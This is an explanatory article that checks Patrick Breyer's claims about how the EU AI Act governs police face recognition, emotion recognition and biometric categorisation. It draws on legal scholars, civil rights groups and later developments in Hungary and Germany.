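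The list also includes "environmental crime" without a definition. Legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the listed crimes have no common European definition, so the same conduct could justify live cameras in one country but not in another. Several governments had wanted dozens more crimes on the list, according to the journalists' network Investigate Europe.

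Even when police have a permitted purpose, a court or authority must approve each use. It can do so only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the use to the time, area and people strictly required. In an emergency police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, and cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

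Police must also notify the data protection authority of each use. But the Act doesn't say they must do so when they apply for approval, as the legal scholar Douwe Korff noted in an article quoted by the trade news site Biometric Update. The authority may only find out afterwards.

These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to use them. That law must set out the procedure and specify which purposes and crimes it covers. A country can, for example, allow live face recognition only to search for missing people, or not allow it at all.

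Breyer was right that the Act would still let governments use live face recognition, but "ubiquitous" surveillance would break the conditions in Article 5. The safeguards don't address his basic objection, that police must scan everyone to find one person, because they only restrict whom police look for, where and for how long.

### The 6,000 wanted people

Patrick Breyer gave no source for his figure of over 6,000 people wanted for crimes on the Act's list. One version of his statement has footnotes, but they lead only to a Parliament press release and a leaked draft of the Act. When he made the same argument in 2021, he wrote of "thousands" of suspects.

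The European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2023) contains the nearest official numbers. EU countries issued 14,789 of these warrants in 2021. The categories closest to the Act's list, such as terrorism, drugs, homicide and human trafficking, account for about 3,950 of them. But five countries, including Germany, did not break down their 4,973 warrants by offence. If theirs followed the same pattern, the total would be about 5,950, which is close to Breyer's figure.

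This is a rough estimate. The categories are broader than the Act's list (Romania counted document forgery among non-fatal offences against the person), and some warrants appear in more than one category. The statistics also count warrants issued in one year, not people still at large. Still, 6,000 is believable. It may even be too low for Breyer's purpose, since the Act doesn't require a European arrest warrant, so police could also use live cameras to look for suspects wanted only in their own country.

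The existence of 6,000 wanted people does not mean the Act permits permanent surveillance of any public space. If a murder suspect were somewhere in Europe, police would still need some evidence that scanning faces at Cologne's main station was necessary to find that person. They would also have to stop when the approved period ended.

The Act sets no maximum period, however, and does not rule out renewals. If a court approved every request, the cameras at a busy station could run for a long time. Breyer presented his scenario as something the Act allows, but it could happen only if courts failed to apply the conditions.

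### Stored footage

The claim about petty offences is much better supported. Article 26(10) applies when police use retrospective identification to look for someone suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence". It contains no list of crimes and no minimum sentence.

Police need approval from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can ask for it beforehand or up to 48 hours later. Giannini and Tas note that they can ask afterwards even if there was no emergency. Police don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if they have objective facts linking that person to the offence. This is a large exemption, because identifying an unknown person is an obvious reason to use the technology.

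If a camera filmed one of the graffiti sprayers Breyer mentioned, police could run the person's face through a database without anyone's approval. They would need approval to trace the same person through footage from across the city. In both cases, the Act requires that spraying the wall be a crime, but it doesn't have to be a serious one.

The Act also bars police from searching footage in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. Recital 95, part of the law's introductory text, adds that retrospective identification should be proportionate and should not lead to indiscriminate surveillance. A court could well decide that face recognition goes too far for minor graffiti, but it would have to decide case by case because the Act does not exclude petty crimes as such.

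Svenja Hahn, who negotiated the Act for Renew Europe, complained in January 2024 that governments had loosened the rules on retrospective identification after the December deal, and that police could now use the technology without court approval. According to Parliament's press release, the deal had limited its use to people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime". Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reports that the conditions had changed by 22 December, when the Council had drafted the full legal text.

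The adopted text supports most of this complaint, since it no longer contains the word "serious" and it exempts first identifications. It is less clear that governments went back on an agreement. Florian Bodoky (2024) reported in *EU: draft law promoting facial recognition*, on the website of the retailer Galaxus, that the Council's own announcement of the deal had omitted the serious-crime limit, so the two sides may have understood the deal differently from the start.

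Bodoky also reported Hahn's criticism that police could use face recognition for minor administrative offences. That seems wrong for the final text, which refers to criminal offences. Hahn's other criticism was that footage might count as "retrospective" after only a few minutes, letting police avoid the stricter rules for live identification. To prevent this, the Act counts identification after "limited short delays" as real-time, but it doesn't define how long a short delay is.

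What counts as a crime also varies between countries. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, gave the example of abortion in Poland.

### Behaviour, emotions and race

Breyer was right that the Act would not stop governments from monitoring behaviour in public. None of the bans in Article 5 covers software that detects unusual movements without identifying anyone, and Parliament had rejected such a ban in June 2023. France had already authorised a form of this technology for the 2024 Paris Olympics, to detect events such as abandoned bags and crowd surges. The Act classifies some software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data as high-risk, but this classification imposes duties and does not ban the software.

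He was also right about "video lie detectors". The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, not police stations or borders. Annex III lists police "polygraphs or similar tools" among the high-risk systems, so the Act clearly leaves room for police to use them. *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, from the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, made the same criticism and pointed out that such systems lack a credible scientific basis. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) called for a complete ban on emotion recognition in its response to the vote, *EU: AI Act passed in Parliament fails to ban harmful biometric technologies*.

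The claim about race is harder to judge. Article 5(1)(g) bans using biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race, and the ban applies to public authorities too. But it does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully obtained biometric data, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

On a narrow reading, the exception lets police sort images by something like hair colour, an example from the Act's recitals, but a broad reading would also let them sort faces by race. Investigate Europe reported that France had pushed to allow searches for people by visible signs of religion or political opinion, such as a badge, in cases involving violent extremism or terrorism.

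Data protection law also prohibits police profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race. The Act does leave a gap here, as Breyer said, but he was wrong to present racial classification as simply allowed.

### What "legitimise" means

Before the Act, the main EU rules on police use of biometric data came from the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It allows police to process such data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and normally only where a law permits it. Giannini and Tas note that, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, copying this general rule into national law is not enough and countries need a more precise law. In late 2024 many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, did not have one.

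The directive doesn't list the crimes that can justify live face recognition. For example, a government could have tried to pass a law allowing it for burglary and argued in court that this was strictly necessary. The AI Act rules this out because burglary is not on its list of crimes. The Act narrows what national law may authorise for live identification, but does not authorise any use itself.

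Giannini and Tas note that Recital 38 gives the Act's rules on live identification priority over the directive's rules on biometric data, so in theory police might claim a power under the Act that national law had never given them. But they conclude that countries can use the exceptions only by passing their own laws, which is also the more natural reading of Article 5(5).

For stored footage, the Act adds to the existing conditions. In a joint analysis from April 2024, AlgorithmWatch and other groups argued that suspicion of any crime would be enough, "a lower threshold" than under data protection law. That comparison is a little misleading because Article 26(10) leaves the data protection rules in the Law Enforcement Directive in force, so police have to meet both tests.

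AlgorithmWatch and its partners also said that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some uses of live face recognition for the first time in the EU. National laws could already have allowed such uses under the directive, but the Act is the first EU law to spell out when police may use the technology. The groups worried that partial bans would signal that some biometric mass surveillance was acceptable. This is close to Breyer's "instruction manual" argument, and the text of the law can't settle it.

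ARTICLE 19 welcomed several of the bans but thought the exceptions for live identification were wide and lacked sufficient safeguards. Amnesty International argued from its research in New York, Hyderabad and elsewhere that no safeguards could prevent the harm. If Amnesty is right, shortening the list of crimes would not have fixed the law.

Responding for AlgorithmWatch, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) noted in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* that the restrictions on face recognition did not apply to private companies or administrative authorities. (The EU's general data protection law still applies to them.) They also criticised the national security exemption, under which the Act does not apply at all to systems that governments use solely for that purpose. Breyer's list left this exemption out, although it may be the easiest way for a government to avoid the limits. But Vieth-Ditlmann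 and Aszódi stressed that countries could go further than the Act and ban biometric surveillance completely.

### What has happened since February 2025

Two days after the bans in Article 5 took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts will have to decide what "strictly necessary" means.

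There is little evidence so far of how the bans work in practice. A year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Authorities had only been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, and many countries have split the job between several bodies, so the lack of announced action does not show that everyone was complying.

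*Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, a post on the blog of the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, describes what it calls the first decision on authorising biometric identification. The authority reportedly considered the effect on people's rights and the type of place involved, as well as whether the technology worked. This is how the Act is meant to work, but one case on a law firm's blog is weak evidence.

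The Act's limits on identifying people in stored footage (Article 26(10)) do not apply yet. The omnibus postponed them, along with other high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027, and police forces that already have an identification system for stored footage by then may have until August 2030. In the meantime, police must follow data protection law and national law, but not the Act's rules on approval and record-keeping. The conditions for live identification are already in force.

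Hungary is the clearest test of Breyer's warning. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to ban assemblies that break the country's "child protection" rules, which restrict the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The main target was Budapest Pride. The law also let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned march, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The march went ahead that June with a very large crowd, and police later said they would not fine the participants.

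The AI Act does not permit police to use live face recognition to identify people at a banned march, because attending one is not on the Act's list of crimes and does not carry a four-year sentence. Police could try to avoid the ban by identifying marchers from recordings afterwards, and the Act's limits on that had not started to apply. Breyer was right to worry about how Hungary's government would use face recognition, but the government did not need the AI Act for guidance, since Hungary's law on police face recognition dates from 2015.

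In Germany, the dispute has been about draft laws from 2026 that would let police compare a suspect's face with pictures posted online. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil rights organisation, warned that this would make anonymity online practically impossible, and that pictures from demonstrations or religious services could reveal people's political views or sexual orientation. AlgorithmWatch (2026) called on the government to withdraw the drafts and ban biometric mass recognition. It noted that the previous coalition had wanted similar powers in 2024, despite having promised to keep biometric recognition out of public spaces.

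The Left party in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, argued in a motion that the AI Act's exceptions undermine its ban on live identification, and called for Germany to close the gaps through its own rules.

These plans fit Breyer's prediction that governments would expand face recognition, but they are weak evidence that the Act encouraged them. The 2024 proposals followed a deadly knife attack in Solingen, which is a more obvious explanation. Critics of those proposals cited the Act against them. It bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and police would struggle to search the internet for a face without such a database.
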